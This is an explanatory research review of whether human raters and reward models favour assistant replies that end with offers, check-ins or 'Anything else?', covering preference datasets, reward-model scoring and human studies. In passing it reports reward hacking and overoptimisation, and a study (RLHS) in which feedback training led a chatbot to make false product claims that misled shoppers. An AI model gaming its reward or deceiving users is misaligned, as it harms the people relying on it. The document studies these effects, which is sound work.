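# Do human raters and reward models favour replies that end with check-ins, offers and questions?

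## Closing invitations and how preference training scores them

A closing invitation is a last sentence in a chat assistant's reply that invites the user to continue, such as "Would you like me to draft that email?", "Does that make sense?" or "Anything else?" Assistants built on large language models often end replies this way, whether or not the user needs more. One suspected cause is preference training, in which people pick the better of two replies, developers fit a reward model to score replies based on those choices, and they then train the assistant to get higher scores. If the raters or the reward model even slightly favour replies that end with an invitation, training could make the assistant add one habitually.

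Closing invitations are familiar enough that OpenAI has announced a fix for a similar habit. According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a March 16 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, a fast model for everyday questions, "reduces teaser-style phrasing". The entry's first example is "If you want…". OpenAI gave no cause, so we can't tell from the entry whether preference training produced the phrase.

### One answer, five endings

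Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk, and the assistant replies, "Six minutes from when the water boils, then straight into cold water." The reply could stop there or add one more line.

| Ending | Last line | What the line does |
|---|---|---|
| None | (the reply stops at "cold water") | Nothing |
| Check-in | "Does that make sense?" | Asks whether the reply worked |
| Closing offer | "Would you like me to list the times for medium and hard yolks?" | Proposes further work |
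| Generic closing question | "Anything else?" | Invites more, in words that would fit any reply |
| Sign-off | "Hope this helps!" | Adds a courtesy and invites nothing |

Check-ins, closing offers and generic closing questions are all closing invitations. Sign-offs are a useful comparison because they add similar warmth and a few words without inviting a reply. If raters liked sign-offs as much as offers, they probably wouldn't be responding to the invitation itself.

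Two other kinds of question appear at the end of replies. In a clarifying question, the assistant asks for information it needs to do the task well. If the user had asked only "How long should I boil an egg?", then "Runny or firm?" would be a good clarifying question, since the boiling time depends on the user's preference. A topical follow-up question, such as "What are you having with it?", is about the user's subject, but the assistant can do the task without knowing the answer.

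A study that counts all closing questions together would treat a formulaic sign-off and a useful question as the same thing. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model to write a counsellor's next reply, while a second language model looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. One habit it flagged was the formulaic wrap-up, such as "Anything else I can support you with?" Yet all four sample replies that the paper prints from its corrected model end with a question about the patient's own story, and asking such questions is much of a counsellor's job.

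### How a choice becomes a habit

The best-known method for using preferences to shape a model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

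Preference training uses pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two replies to one prompt and picks the better one. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) represents each comparison as a prompt, reply A, reply B and a label for the winner. Language models typically write both replies, and a person usually supplies the label. The label doesn't record the reason for the choice. A rater who picks the egg answer with the closing offer may have liked the offer, preferred the clearer wording, or chosen at random.

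Comparing two replies also can't measure a preference for a feature they share. Movva and colleagues call the features that differ between the two replies the dataset's "measurable preferences". If the model that wrote the pairs ends every reply with an offer, the labels can't show whether people want offers.

The reward model turns these choices into numbers. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns a score, r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

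P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Two answers with equal scores each have a one-half probability of being picked. If the egg answer scores 1.2 with a closing offer and 1.0 without it, the gap is 0.2. Sigmoid(0.2) is about 0.55, so the reward model predicts that raters will pick the version with the offer 55 times in 100. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters had picked the offer in 55 of 100 such pairs, the best-fitting gap would be about 0.2. Adding ten points to both scores would not change any prediction, because predictions depend only on the gap.

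In real datasets, the two replies in a pair usually differ in accuracy, tone, length, layout and ending, and the rater gives a single verdict on the whole reply. From many thousands of these verdicts, the reward model learns only approximately which features go with winning. The counselling reward model that Baldo and colleagues used learned from roughly 30,000 examples of clinical psychologists' preferences and agreed with its test labels about 78% of the time.

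The next step is to train the chat model itself. In the same study, the chat model wrote 16 replies to each prompt and the reward model scored them. The update raised the likelihood of replies that scored above the group's average and lowered the likelihood of the rest. If replies with a closing offer score above the average slightly more often than replies without one, the update makes closing offers more likely, even if nobody intended that. Lambert notes that RLHF tunes whole responses, whereas the earlier stage, instruction fine-tuning, trains the model to predict example text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An above-average score therefore reinforces the closing line along with the rest of the reply, even if the earlier text earned the score.

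The habit may instead come from that earlier stage. If the example replies already end with offers, the model can learn the habit by imitating them, before raters compare any replies.

Developers can put preferences to use in several ways, and three names recur:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback** fits a reward model and then, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises it, raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of unfavoured ones.
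- **Direct preference optimisation** (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the chat model on the pairs themselves, so that each chosen reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.
- **Best-of-n sampling** leaves the chat model unchanged, draws n replies to a prompt, and returns the one with the highest reward-model score.

All of these favour whatever the choices favoured, including anything they favoured by accident. Lambert describes the reward as "at best a proxy objective" and warns that training can push too hard on it. This failure, called overoptimisation, is training against a reward model past the point where higher scores mean better replies. How much overoptimisation can widen a gap of 0.2 is a separate mathematical question.

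### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Raters favour replies that end with an offer" can mean at least three things.

**The correlation claim** is that replies with closing invitations win more often than replies without them. This can be true even if the last line has no effect on the rating. Suppose a stronger model gives better answers and also ends more of them with offers. Replies with offers will then win more often because the answers are better.

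The causal claim is that adding a closing offer to a reply, with everything else unchanged, makes more people choose it. Testing this requires a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of one reply that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature.

**The no-benefit claim** is that replies with closing invitations are preferred even though the invitations do nothing for the user. Of the claims, only this one would make the preference a flaw in the training signal, since a reward model should give a higher score to an offer that users accept and find useful.

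Each claim also needs to specify whether it is about people or reward models, because the two can differ. Movva and colleagues note that the features they find correlate with annotators' choices but may not cause them, and that a model can learn a feature whether or not it influenced those choices. Raters could therefore be indifferent to closing offers, and a reward model fitted to their choices could still give a reply a higher score for ending with one, if offers and good answers tended to occur together in the data.

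A reward-model bias is a reward model's consistent preference for a feature that does not make the reply better for the user. To test for such biases automatically, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use language models to rewrite replies into counterfactual pairs, with and without a given feature. They count the feature as a bias if the reward model scores the version with it higher on average, but a separate LLM judge (a language model prompted to compare replies in place of a person) picks that version less than half the time. One of the 17 candidate biases that survived their search is a preference for replies that end with the exact phrase "Hope this helps!" in answers to questions about debugging Python code.

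Their test for bias is stricter than the plain definition. A closing line that neither helps nor harms users should score near one half with the judge, so the test would not flag it. A reward model that keeps adding points for that line would still be biased in the ordinary sense, and many closing invitations might be harmless but useless in this way.

### Why one comparison can't show whether an offer was useful

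A rater who reads "Would you like me to list the times for medium and hard yolks?" can hardly ever accept the offer, because the comparison stops at the end of the reply. Any benefit would come from the list itself, and most of the drawbacks would also come later, such as an extra round of conversation or an incorrect list. Even when the conversation continues, the rater has already voted, so the vote can only reflect how the offer looks.

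Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, describe the same limit for clarifying questions. In standard data collection, annotators see the conversation so far and rank candidates for the assistant's next turn, so it is hard to tell whether a question would have helped. They speculate that this is why language models so often guess what a user meant when they should ask. They propose "double-turn" labelling, in which the annotator answers the clarifying question and sees the assistant's next reply before giving a preference. If a question and a direct answer are rated equally, the direct answer is preferred, so that the model doesn't learn to ask needless questions. In experiments with simulated users and short factual questions, models trained on these labels beat models trained on standard ones by 4 to 5% on F1, a measure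 of how well their answers matched the ones that different users expected.

That result doesn't transfer directly to closing offers, where the bias may well run the other way. A clarifying question often replaces the answer, so the rater compares an incomplete reply with a complete one. A closing offer comes after the answer, so the rater sees nothing missing and may expect more help to follow. But raters could just as easily find the offer tiresome, so the single-turn limit doesn't predict whether offers score too high or too low, only that the score doesn't measure their usefulness. A fair test would adapt the double-turn method by having raters accept or decline the offer and read the next reply before choosing.

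In at least one setting, ratings given in the moment differed greatly from the outcome. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), participants questioned a chatbot while shopping for a product with a required feature. They rated the chatbot once after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase had the feature. A model trained on immediate feedback averaged 3.74 out of 5 at first and 2.65 in hindsight. Its actual usefulness to the shoppers was −0.16, on a scale where a purchase without the required feature counts as −1, buying nothing as 0, and the cheapest suitable purchase as 1. A second model, trained on feedback given after simulated outcomes, averaged 3.69 at first and 3.71 in hindsight, with a usefulness of 0.43.

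The first kind of training encouraged false claims about the products, which are more serious than a closing line, and the study didn't test offers or check-ins. But Liang and colleagues argue that a rater who judges a reply before seeing the outcome is rating a predicted outcome, and that the reply can sway this prediction. A rater judging a closing offer makes a similar, smaller prediction about whether the offer will help.

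Comparing one pair of replies at a time also misses repetition. One "Anything else?" is polite and the twentieth in an afternoon is irritating, but a rater who sees only one pair can't mark it down for repetition. Baldo and colleagues make this point about replies that open with "Okay", which are harmless on their own but become a problem once most replies open that way.

### Which evidence can test which claim

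No single method covers all three claims.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Preference datasets | Check whether replies with a given ending won more often | The correlation claim, for people |
| Research on how people react to questions | Observe or vary questions in conversation | Whether the causal claim is plausible for people; the setting is rarely a pairwise comparison |
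| Counterfactual pairs | Score or compare two versions of one reply | The causal claim, for whoever or whatever does the choosing |
| Counterfactual pairs with a separate judge | Ask the judge whether the favoured version is better | The no-benefit claim, as far as the judge is trustworthy |
| Training runs | Train against a reward model and count the habits that spread | Whether a preference in the scores grows into a habit |
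| Deployed assistants | Count closing lines and read companies' own accounts | Whether the habit exists; none of the three claims directly |
| Judgements after a later turn or an outcome | Let the rater see what the reply led to | The no-benefit claim |

Preference datasets are by far the largest source, but they can seem to favour closing offers when they only favour longer replies. Every closing line adds words, and reward models are known to favour longer replies, as well as some kinds of formatting. Movva and colleagues address this by reporting a win-rate difference, which is the change in the predicted chance of being preferred when a reply has a feature, with length held constant. This measure doesn't control for other things that may accompany a closing offer, such as a friendlier tone or a better model behind the reply.

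## What preference datasets show about closing questions and offers

Movva and colleagues searched seven public preference datasets for features that correlate with a reply being preferred. In HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with early assistants that Anthropic released in 2022, replies with a generic closing question such as "Anything else?" had a win rate 8 percentage points higher than replies without one. Explicit offers of help made almost no difference in the same data. Replies that asked follow-up questions did worse in PRISM, a later collection of chatbot conversations, but better on Reddit. Preference data therefore show a correlation between closing lines and winning for one kind of line in one old dataset, and the raters may not have been responding to the line itself.

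### How the method finds a closing question

In most earlier work, researchers picked a feature, such as length or flattery, and checked whether raters liked it. Movva and colleagues first look for differences between paired replies, then check which ones correlate with raters' choices.

They first turn each reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Subtracting reply B's numbers from reply A's describes how the two differ, but not in a form a person can read. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, a small neural network that has to rebuild its input from a few active features. It has 32 features for each dataset, with an average of four active per pair. A feature is positive if reply A has more of it, negative if reply B does, and zero if it doesn't distinguish them.

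Suppose answer A to a question about eggs ends with "Anything else?" and answer B ends with "cold water". A feature that compares whether the two answers end with a question would be positive for this pair. It would be zero if both did.

To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strongly active and writes a short description of what separates the replies. It does this five times with different samples. A smaller model then takes 300 fresh pairs and marks which reply fits each description better. Movva and colleagues keep the description that best tracks the feature's values, and they drop the feature if the match could be due to chance. About 20 of the 32 features remain in a typical dataset. Even so, the average correlation between descriptions and features is only 0.33, so "asks a generic closing question" is a rough name for a pattern that may include other things.

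The last step brings in the raters' choices, using a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(α + β·z + γ·d)

z is the feature's value for the pair, and d is the difference in word count. The constant α captures any remaining tendency to pick reply A, which should be small because the researchers shuffle the order of the replies. A positive β means that replies with more of the feature are chosen more often than their length alone would predict.

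To get the win-rate difference from β, Movva and colleagues take A's predicted chance of winning in pairs where A has more of the feature and subtract its chance in pairs where B has more. For two otherwise equal replies, +8% means the one with the closing question wins 54% of the time and the other 46%. That is a Bradley-Terry score gap of about 0.16, a little smaller than the 0.2 in the egg example.

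The researchers first filtered out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, because they expected correctness to dominate those choices and embeddings capture correctness poorly. This was sensible for their purposes, but it excludes some of the most natural places for a closing offer, such as "Want me to write tests for this?" after a piece of code.

### The results

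These rows from the paper's full feature lists show the features most closely related to closing lines, and some about questions in general. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the two replies differ on the feature.

| Dataset | Feature | Win-rate difference | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Asks a generic closing question | +8% | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Explicitly offers help | 1% (printed without a sign) | 8% |
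| HH-RLHF | Expresses affirmation or well-wishing | 0% | 11% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7% | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Asks the user "why" as a follow-up | +4% | 8% |
| PRISM | Asks a follow-up question to clarify or elaborate | −5% | 27% |
| Reddit | Doesn't ask the user follow-up questions | −9% | 11% |
| Chatbot Arena | Omits pleasantries and commentary about the reply | +5% | 14% |
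| Chatbot Arena | Gives direct answers without commentary, reframing or small talk | −6% | 12% |

Only the first row clearly describes a closing invitation. The description of the feature for offers of help isn't specific to the last line, so the feature could include closing offers, but it could just as well include opening ones such as "How can I help?"

Taken at face value, the HH-RLHF rows suggest that raters liked the question more than the warmth. Well-wishing, the closest item in the list to a sign-off, made no difference. If politeness alone explained the 8 points, well-wishing should have had some effect too. However, an offer invites the user to continue as much as "Anything else?" does, and the offer row is close to zero. Any explanation based on a general liking for invitations would have to account for that difference.

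Some of these differences may be noise. After correcting for the number of tests, Movva and colleagues find that 15 of the 24 HH-RLHF features significantly predict choice. The generic closing question is very likely among the 15, since only five features have a larger win-rate difference, but the offer of help probably isn't. The Chatbot Arena results are less clear. Ten of the 22 features there show a difference of 5 points or more, but only seven of the 22 are significant, so at least three of those ten differences could be due to chance. The ten include both Arena rows in the table, which seem to contradict each other.

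Other rows conflict as well. On Arena, the difference is −3% for answering immediately without clarifying questions and −4% for asking clarifying questions or giving caveats before answering. If the descriptions were exact, these would be near opposites and couldn't both be negative. Similarly, HH-RLHF has positive differences for both direct advice instead of clarifying questions (+7%) and asking for clarification instead of giving advice (+3%). Most likely, each feature is active on a different set of pairs, and the short descriptions hide what those pairs have in common. A small difference is therefore weak evidence on its own, even when the feature's description is plausible.

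None of the feature lists for the other three datasets (Community Alignment, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 preference mixture) includes a closing question or offer. For Community Alignment, this is because a single model wrote all four candidate replies to each prompt, under an instruction to express diverse values. The replies therefore differ much more in content than in style, and perhaps hardly at all in how they end.

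### What else could explain the HH-RLHF figure

The simplest alternative explanation is that "Anything else?" is sometimes the right answer. If a user writes, "Thanks, that's really helpful," then "You're welcome! Is there anything else I can help with?" is a better reply than more advice or lengthy thanks in return. A rater who picks it is rewarding a sensible response to thanks, which happens to include a closing question.

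HH-RLHF does contain such moments. Another of its features, failing to acknowledge the user's thanks, has a win-rate difference of −5%. The two replies differ on this feature in 4% of pairs, compared with 9% for the closing question. Even if all of those pairs also differed in the closing question, they would make up less than half of the closing-question pairs. But the 4% leaves out conversations where both replies say "you're welcome" and only one goes on to ask a question, so the true overlap could be larger.

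The features can't settle this because they come from the replies alone, without the prompt. That hardly matters for most datasets. Adding interactions between prompt and reply raised the average AUC, a measure of predictive accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, from 0.717 to 0.726. The gain was larger on HH-RLHF, from 0.647 to 0.674. How well a reply suited the user's message seems to have mattered more there than elsewhere, as one would expect if some of the winning replies were good answers to small talk.

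Model quality could also explain the figure. Avoiding references to robots, aliens or whether the speaker is human scores +10% in HH-RLHF, which suggests how erratic the replies could be. Compared with an erratic reply, a stock customer-service line at least suggests that the model has followed the conversation. Raters comparing two competent answers from a current assistant wouldn't need that reassurance.

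Harmful requests may also affect the figure for closing questions. HH-RLHF includes many conversations in which users ask for something dangerous or cruel, and its raters favoured replies that deflected. A standard way to deflect is a short refusal followed by "Is there anything else I can help you with?" If that pattern is common in the data, some of the raters' preference for refusals would be attributed to the closing question. Movva and colleagues don't break the figure down by type of prompt, so the size of this effect is unknown.

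All these explanations are somewhat more plausible because the method explains so little on HH-RLHF. A reward model trained directly on the dataset reaches an AUC of 0.789, while the sparse features reach 0.587. The features therefore achieve only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, compared with 93% on Chatbot Arena. This suggests that the listed features miss much of what influenced HH-RLHF raters, and the closing question may be a proxy for some of it. The researchers also repeated the HH-RLHF analysis with a different embedding model and a different random seed, and found similar features each time. Of the ten matched pairs of features printed as examples, several concern clarifying questions and none concerns a generic closing question.

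*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) adds records of raters' reading to their preference judgements. In one pair of replies it reproduces, a user asks for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One of the replies ends with "I hope this helps" and an offer of other recipes. The reply that the rater chose contains a claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, and the rater's gaze concentrated on that phrase. Because so much besides the offer could have affected the choice, a label on a pair like this is close to useless as evidence about offers. Eye-tracking could help with the more basic question of whether raters read the last line at all before they choose.

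### Why the datasets disagree

The rows conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. "Anything else?" comes after an answer, while PRISM's follow-up question "to clarify or elaborate" may replace the answer. Raters could like the first and dislike the second without contradicting themselves.

The second kind of question looks especially bad in PRISM, whose participants talked to 21 different models about values and contested subjects such as abortion and religion. The strongest feature, at +44%, is giving an informative answer of several sentences instead of refusing or offering a brief acknowledgement. A model that responds to a hard question with "What do you think?" has avoided answering it. The regression controls for word count but not substance, so some of the −5% for follow-up questions could be a penalty for evasion. Movva and colleagues also kept only each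 participant's top-ranked and bottom-ranked replies out of four, which gives clearer contrasts but means the losing replies are often bad in several ways.

Unlike the chatbot datasets, the Reddit dataset consists of comments that people wrote on posts and other readers voted on. The researchers counted a comment as the winner if it had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the comment it was paired with. Comments without follow-up questions did worse by 9 points. One possible reason is that Reddit readers can upvote a good question after seeing the exchange it started, whereas a rater in a pairwise comparison has to choose before the conversation continues. But concise, direct advice without requests for clarification has a win-rate difference of +31%, so Redditors evidently don't reward questions in general.

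The voters also had different aims. HH-RLHF annotators were paid to keep a conversation going and judge which reply was better. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models, bring their own prompts and usually want them answered. A visitor who wants a finished cover letter has less use for pleasantries than a paid annotator does. This fits the +5% for omitting pleasantries on Arena, though not the −6% for avoiding small talk.

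A fair comparison would apply a single definition to every dataset. Movva and colleagues did this, using GPT-5 mini to mark 12 features in 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. Some preferences reversed between datasets. For example, flippant jokes were associated with winning on Reddit and Arena but with losing on HH-RLHF. One of the 12 features was answering without a clarifying question, but none was a closing line. Adding closing offers, check-ins and generic closing questions would take little work, since the datasets and code are public. A separate analysis of conversations in which the user has just said thanks would improve the comparison further.

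### A second count on Chatbot Arena

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring closing questions and offers. Its list of personality traits that people had already noticed in chatbots includes "ends with a follow-up question". For each pair of replies, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the one that showed a trait more, or neither. The researchers then compared these picks with the human votes.

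In general Arena data, ending with a follow-up question was among the five traits that voters disfavoured most, with a score of −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to −0.02). Voters most favoured structured formatting, at 0.17, and verbosity, at 0.16. Being more concise scored −0.09, and refusing to answer scored −0.05.

The score, which Findeis and colleagues call strength, needs some unpacking. It multiplies two quantities:

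strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the model picked one reply as showing the trait more. Cohen's kappa, κ, measures how often the picks and the votes agree beyond chance. Because the replies are in random order, chance agreement is one half, and κ is 2p − 1, where p is the proportion of those pairs in which the reply with the trait won. Apart from ties, strength is therefore wins minus losses, divided by all the pairs. A strength of −0.03 means that the reply with the closing question had about three more losses than wins in every 100 comparisons.

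That number can understate the effect of a rare trait. If only 20 of 100 pairs had one reply that ended with a follow-up question and one that didn't, −0.03 would mean that the replies with the question won 42.5% of those 20, which would be a noticeable dislike. If 60 pairs differed in this way, the figure would be 47.5%, which would be barely worth mentioning.

This result isn't directly comparable with the +8% from HH-RLHF, for two reasons. First, the trait covers any follow-up question at the end of a reply, including clarifying questions from a model that hasn't answered yet, which Arena voters have good reason to mark down. Second, strength doesn't control for length, which could bias the result in either direction. A question added after a full answer makes the reply longer, which tends to help on Arena, while a question asked in place of an answer makes it shorter. Without knowing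 the share of each kind, it is hard to tell whether Arena voters mind a closing question after a complete answer.

The result counts against the idea that Arena voters strongly prefer replies that end with questions, because such a preference should have produced a positive score even in a crude measure. The trait doesn't include offers phrased as statements, such as "I can also turn this into a table", so the result doesn't cover them.

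Automatic searches for broader principles are less useful here. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses a language model to read preference pairs and propose principles that would explain the choices. Movva and colleagues ran this method on five of their datasets and tested the top ten principles from each. Of those 50 principles, 28 significantly predicted choices, compared with 43 of 50 features from their own method. The principles tended to be general, such as "directly answers the user's question with specifics", and one that broad would not reveal a preference about the last sentence.

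### What a reward model might take from the data

The original October 2025 version of the paper by Movva and colleagues counted how many features in each dataset "affect preference". The same tables in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 say "predict preference" instead, with the same numbers for closing lines. "Predict" is the right verb because the researchers observed replies that already differed in many ways and did not test the effect of adding a closing question to a reply.

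The model that wrote each reply is an obvious confounder. Arena and PRISM compare replies from different models, and so does *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a more recent dataset of human judgements in which two models answer each prompt. Offers can look popular because a better model often ends its replies with them, or unpopular because a weaker model does.

Stock phrases can become strong markers in this way. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model propose surface patterns and write each as a short true-or-false test in code. They ran the search on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models that labels replies as chosen or rejected. In its maths section, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" multiplied the odds that a reply was a chosen one by about 23. It seems more likely that a model that was good at maths used the phrase often than that the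 phrase improved the maths.

Closing invitations don't appear among the patterns the paper reports. The complete lists for maths and factual accuracy contain seven patterns between them, and the search found none for precise instruction-following. The other three sections each produced between 61 and 195 significant patterns, of which the paper lists only the strongest eight or ten. The closest of these to a closing line is "In summary,", which is associated with rejected replies in a section called Focus. Code can easily detect a question mark at the end of a reply, so this method could have found a strong association. A weak one could easily be among the patterns the paper doesn't list.

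Even a strong association in the data may not carry over to a model trained on it. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this with two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which had to classify whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. One pattern of absolute words, such as "always" in the first sentence and "never" in the second, multiplied the odds of one label by ten. When the researchers edited the pattern out, neither model's predictions changed as they would have if the model relied on it. RoBERTa also didn't rely on three patterns that BERT did. A reward model trained on HH-RLHF might therefore learn the link between "Anything else?" and winning, or it might rely on better clues instead. Finding out requires testing the reward model itself.

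### Raters' reasons and instructions

Some Community Alignment raters wrote short explanations of why they chose a reply, and Movva and colleagues used 5,000 of them to check their features. Using a language model as the judge, they found that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one feature active in that pair of replies, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. So the written reasons are related to the measured differences.

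The raters' explanations are less helpful for closing lines. In the 11 that the paper prints, raters praise practical tips, a clear list or a wide range of ideas, and none mentions how a reply ended. But Community Alignment is the dataset whose replies vary least in style, so raters had little reason to comment on endings. The researchers also point out that people describe their own reasoning poorly. A rater who leaned towards the friendlier reply might sincerely write that it was clearer.

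The instructions that raters receive could matter more than their explanations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected judgements from three to five people per comparison and gave them specific rules. For coding tasks, raters had to check whether the code had enough comments and followed established style. For non-English tasks, they had to penalise replies in the wrong language. A developer could also tell raters how to judge a closing offer, for instance by ignoring it unless the user would probably accept. Without such a rule, each rater has to decide whether "Would you like me to…?" counts as helpful, neutral or padding. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* raters also judged only the assistant's last turn, so the single-turn limit applies here too.

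The questionnaire in *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) covered much that a single preference label leaves out. Raters recruited through Prolific saw three possible responses to a user's message: a direct answer, a follow-up question driven by curiosity, and a follow-up question of another kind. They first picked the response they would prefer, then answered separate questions about which felt most natural and which would make them more likely to continue the conversation. They also judged whether the curious question was helpful, optional or unnecessary, and whether it felt annoying, burdensome, invasive or unsafe.

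Those are different judgements, so a closing offer could easily score well on one and badly on another. A user might be more likely to continue the conversation after "Would you like me to list the times for medium and hard yolks?" and still find the question unnecessary.

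## Why people might prefer a reply that ends with a question

The best-tested reason to expect raters to favour replies that end with a question is that people tend to like conversation partners who ask them questions. But in those tests, the people giving the ratings had answered the questions themselves in live conversations. People who only read the transcripts liked the question-askers no more than other speakers. A rater comparing two replies is somewhere between a partner and an outside reader, so these findings give only weak support to the idea that raters prefer such replies. There are at least five other possible reasons, but most of the evidence on them is indirect.

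### Six explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Interest: a question suggests that the assistant cares about the user, which makes it likeable | Questions about the user's own subject do better than stock ones | "Anything else?" does as well as a question about the user's plans |
| Competence: an offer suggests effort and foresight | Specific offers do better than generic questions | A generic question does better than a specific offer |
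| Politeness: a reply that just stops seems abrupt | Any courteous ending helps, including "Hope this helps!" | Sign-offs add nothing where questions help |
| Option value: the user may accept the offer and loses nothing by ignoring it | Offers of wanted work help, and other offers make no difference | Raters mark a reply down for an offer they don't want |
| Position: the last line is freshest in the rater's mind | The same sentence helps less at the start of the reply | The sentence helps equally wherever it appears |
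| Length: the line makes the reply longer | Any extra sentence of the same length helps as much | An extra fact of the same length adds nothing |

Length is the easiest explanation to check. Offering to list the times for medium and hard yolks adds 13 words to the 12-word egg answer, more than doubling it, while "Anything else?" adds only two. If raters simply preferred longer replies, the offer should help much more than the generic question. In HH-RLHF, the generic question had the larger win-rate difference, and that measure holds length constant, so length is unlikely to be the main reason there. Length could still matter in studies that don't control for it, particularly when the answers are short. In a 300-word reply, the same offer adds only about 4%.

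The HH-RLHF result also fits poorly with the competence explanation, since asking "Anything else?" takes no effort or foresight. However, that dataset's feature for offers of help probably included both vague and specific offers, so the result doesn't clearly test the explanation.

Under the option-value explanation, an offer is worth qv − c to a user, where q is the probability that they accept it, v is what they gain by accepting, and c is the time and attention it takes to read. If ignoring an offer takes no effort, c is zero and the total can't be negative, so nobody should prefer the reply without it. The slightly negative score for closing follow-up questions on Chatbot Arena doesn't fit this version, though some of those questions may have replaced an answer. The conflict disappears if c is slightly above zero. If one user in 20 accepts an offer, it is worthwhile on average only if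 v is more than 20 times c.

Option value also implies that people should prefer a reply that includes the extra material to one that offers it, at least when the material is short. Someone who wants the times for medium and hard yolks, for example, would rather see them straight away.

Raters may read "Anything else?" as good manners, even though it has less practical use in a chat than in a shop or on a helpline. Customers there may lose the chance to raise another matter once the exchange ends, whereas a chat window stays open and users can type another request without being invited. If raters do see the phrase as polite, it should help most in conversations that resemble customer service, such as after a user says thanks, and least after a block of code. Raters could like this phrase even though well-wishing made no difference in HH-RLHF.

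Researchers could test several of these explanations together by adding each of the five endings from the egg example to the same set of complete answers. They would need about 1,200 independent comparisons between each ending and no ending to have an 80% chance of detecting a 54% preference at the usual 5% significance level.

### When a question replaces the answer

The human study in *What Makes a Question Curious?* compares answers with questions directly, but it doesn't test closing lines. Its 50 participants gave 230 sets of judgements on a direct answer, a curiosity-oriented question and a question of another kind. They most often preferred the direct answer and found it the most natural. But they more often chose the curiosity-oriented question as the reply that would make them want to keep thinking or asking about the subject. A chart shows how often they chose each reply, but the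 text doesn't give the percentages.

In the study's sample item, a user is thinking about changing careers but is afraid of regretting it, and there are three possible replies. One is a direct answer that a change can be good if the current role no longer fits, with suggestions for what to compare before deciding. Another is a curiosity-oriented question about what would be hardest to give up and what the user hopes a new career would make possible. The third is "That is a tough one. Would you like me to give a straightforward answer?"

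Both questions replace the answer. The third option is worded like a closing offer, but it offers the answer the user has just asked for. Participants may have turned it down because they wanted that answer, so their choice doesn't show how they would react to an offer at the end of a complete reply.

The design favoured the questions in two ways. The direct answers came from existing chat datasets, while a much newer model wrote the questions, and the researchers mostly picked messages where a question seemed likely to help. However, the order of the options may have favoured the direct answers, which always came first. Participants' preference for direct answers is therefore credible, but its size is uncertain.

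Participants also agreed with each other less than the published figures suggest. When asked which reply they preferred, found most natural or would most want to continue from, an average of 73.5% to 77.4% of an item's raters gave the most common answer. But the 230 judgements covered 93 items, or two or three per item, and with so few raters and three options, random choices would produce around 65%. When asked whether the assistant should ask the curiosity-oriented question at all (yes, optional or no), an average of 61.9% gave the most common answer, about what chance would produce.

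Participants seemed more open to questions when the user wanted advice or help with creative work or framing a research project, and less open when the user wanted an explanation. The egg question is a request for an explanation. The researchers counted a curiosity-oriented question as useful if at least two raters, and at least two-thirds of an item's raters, said that it aroused their curiosity, was acceptable to ask and wasn't a burden. By that standard, 18 of the 93 questions were useful, 39 weren't, and the other 36 were unclear.

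Developers should word the rating task with the difference between what participants preferred and what made them want to continue in mind. These results suggest that raters asked which reply is better will usually choose direct answers. Asking which reply would keep the conversation going, or using conversation length as a measure of quality, will reward more questions.

### Questions and liking in live conversation

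The evidence for the interest explanation comes mainly from conversations between people. Huang, Yeomans and colleagues (2017), in *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask*, paired 398 strangers for 15-minute text chats. They privately told one person in each pair to ask either at least nine questions or at most four. Those told to ask at least nine averaged 10.2 questions, and those told to ask at most four averaged 4.3.

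The partners, who didn't know about the instructions, gave the frequent question-askers an average liking score of 5.79 and the others 5.31. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, so if you picked one partner at random from each group, the frequent question-asker's partner would report more liking about 60% of the time. In a second experiment, with 338 people online, Huang and colleagues gave both partners instructions and found a smaller difference (6.02 against 5.79).

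The question-askers didn't expect this benefit. In the first experiment, people told to ask many questions and people told to ask few made almost the same prediction of how much their partners would like them (5.27 and 5.19). People may therefore respond to questions without realising it, which is one more reason not to rely on raters' own explanations of their choices.

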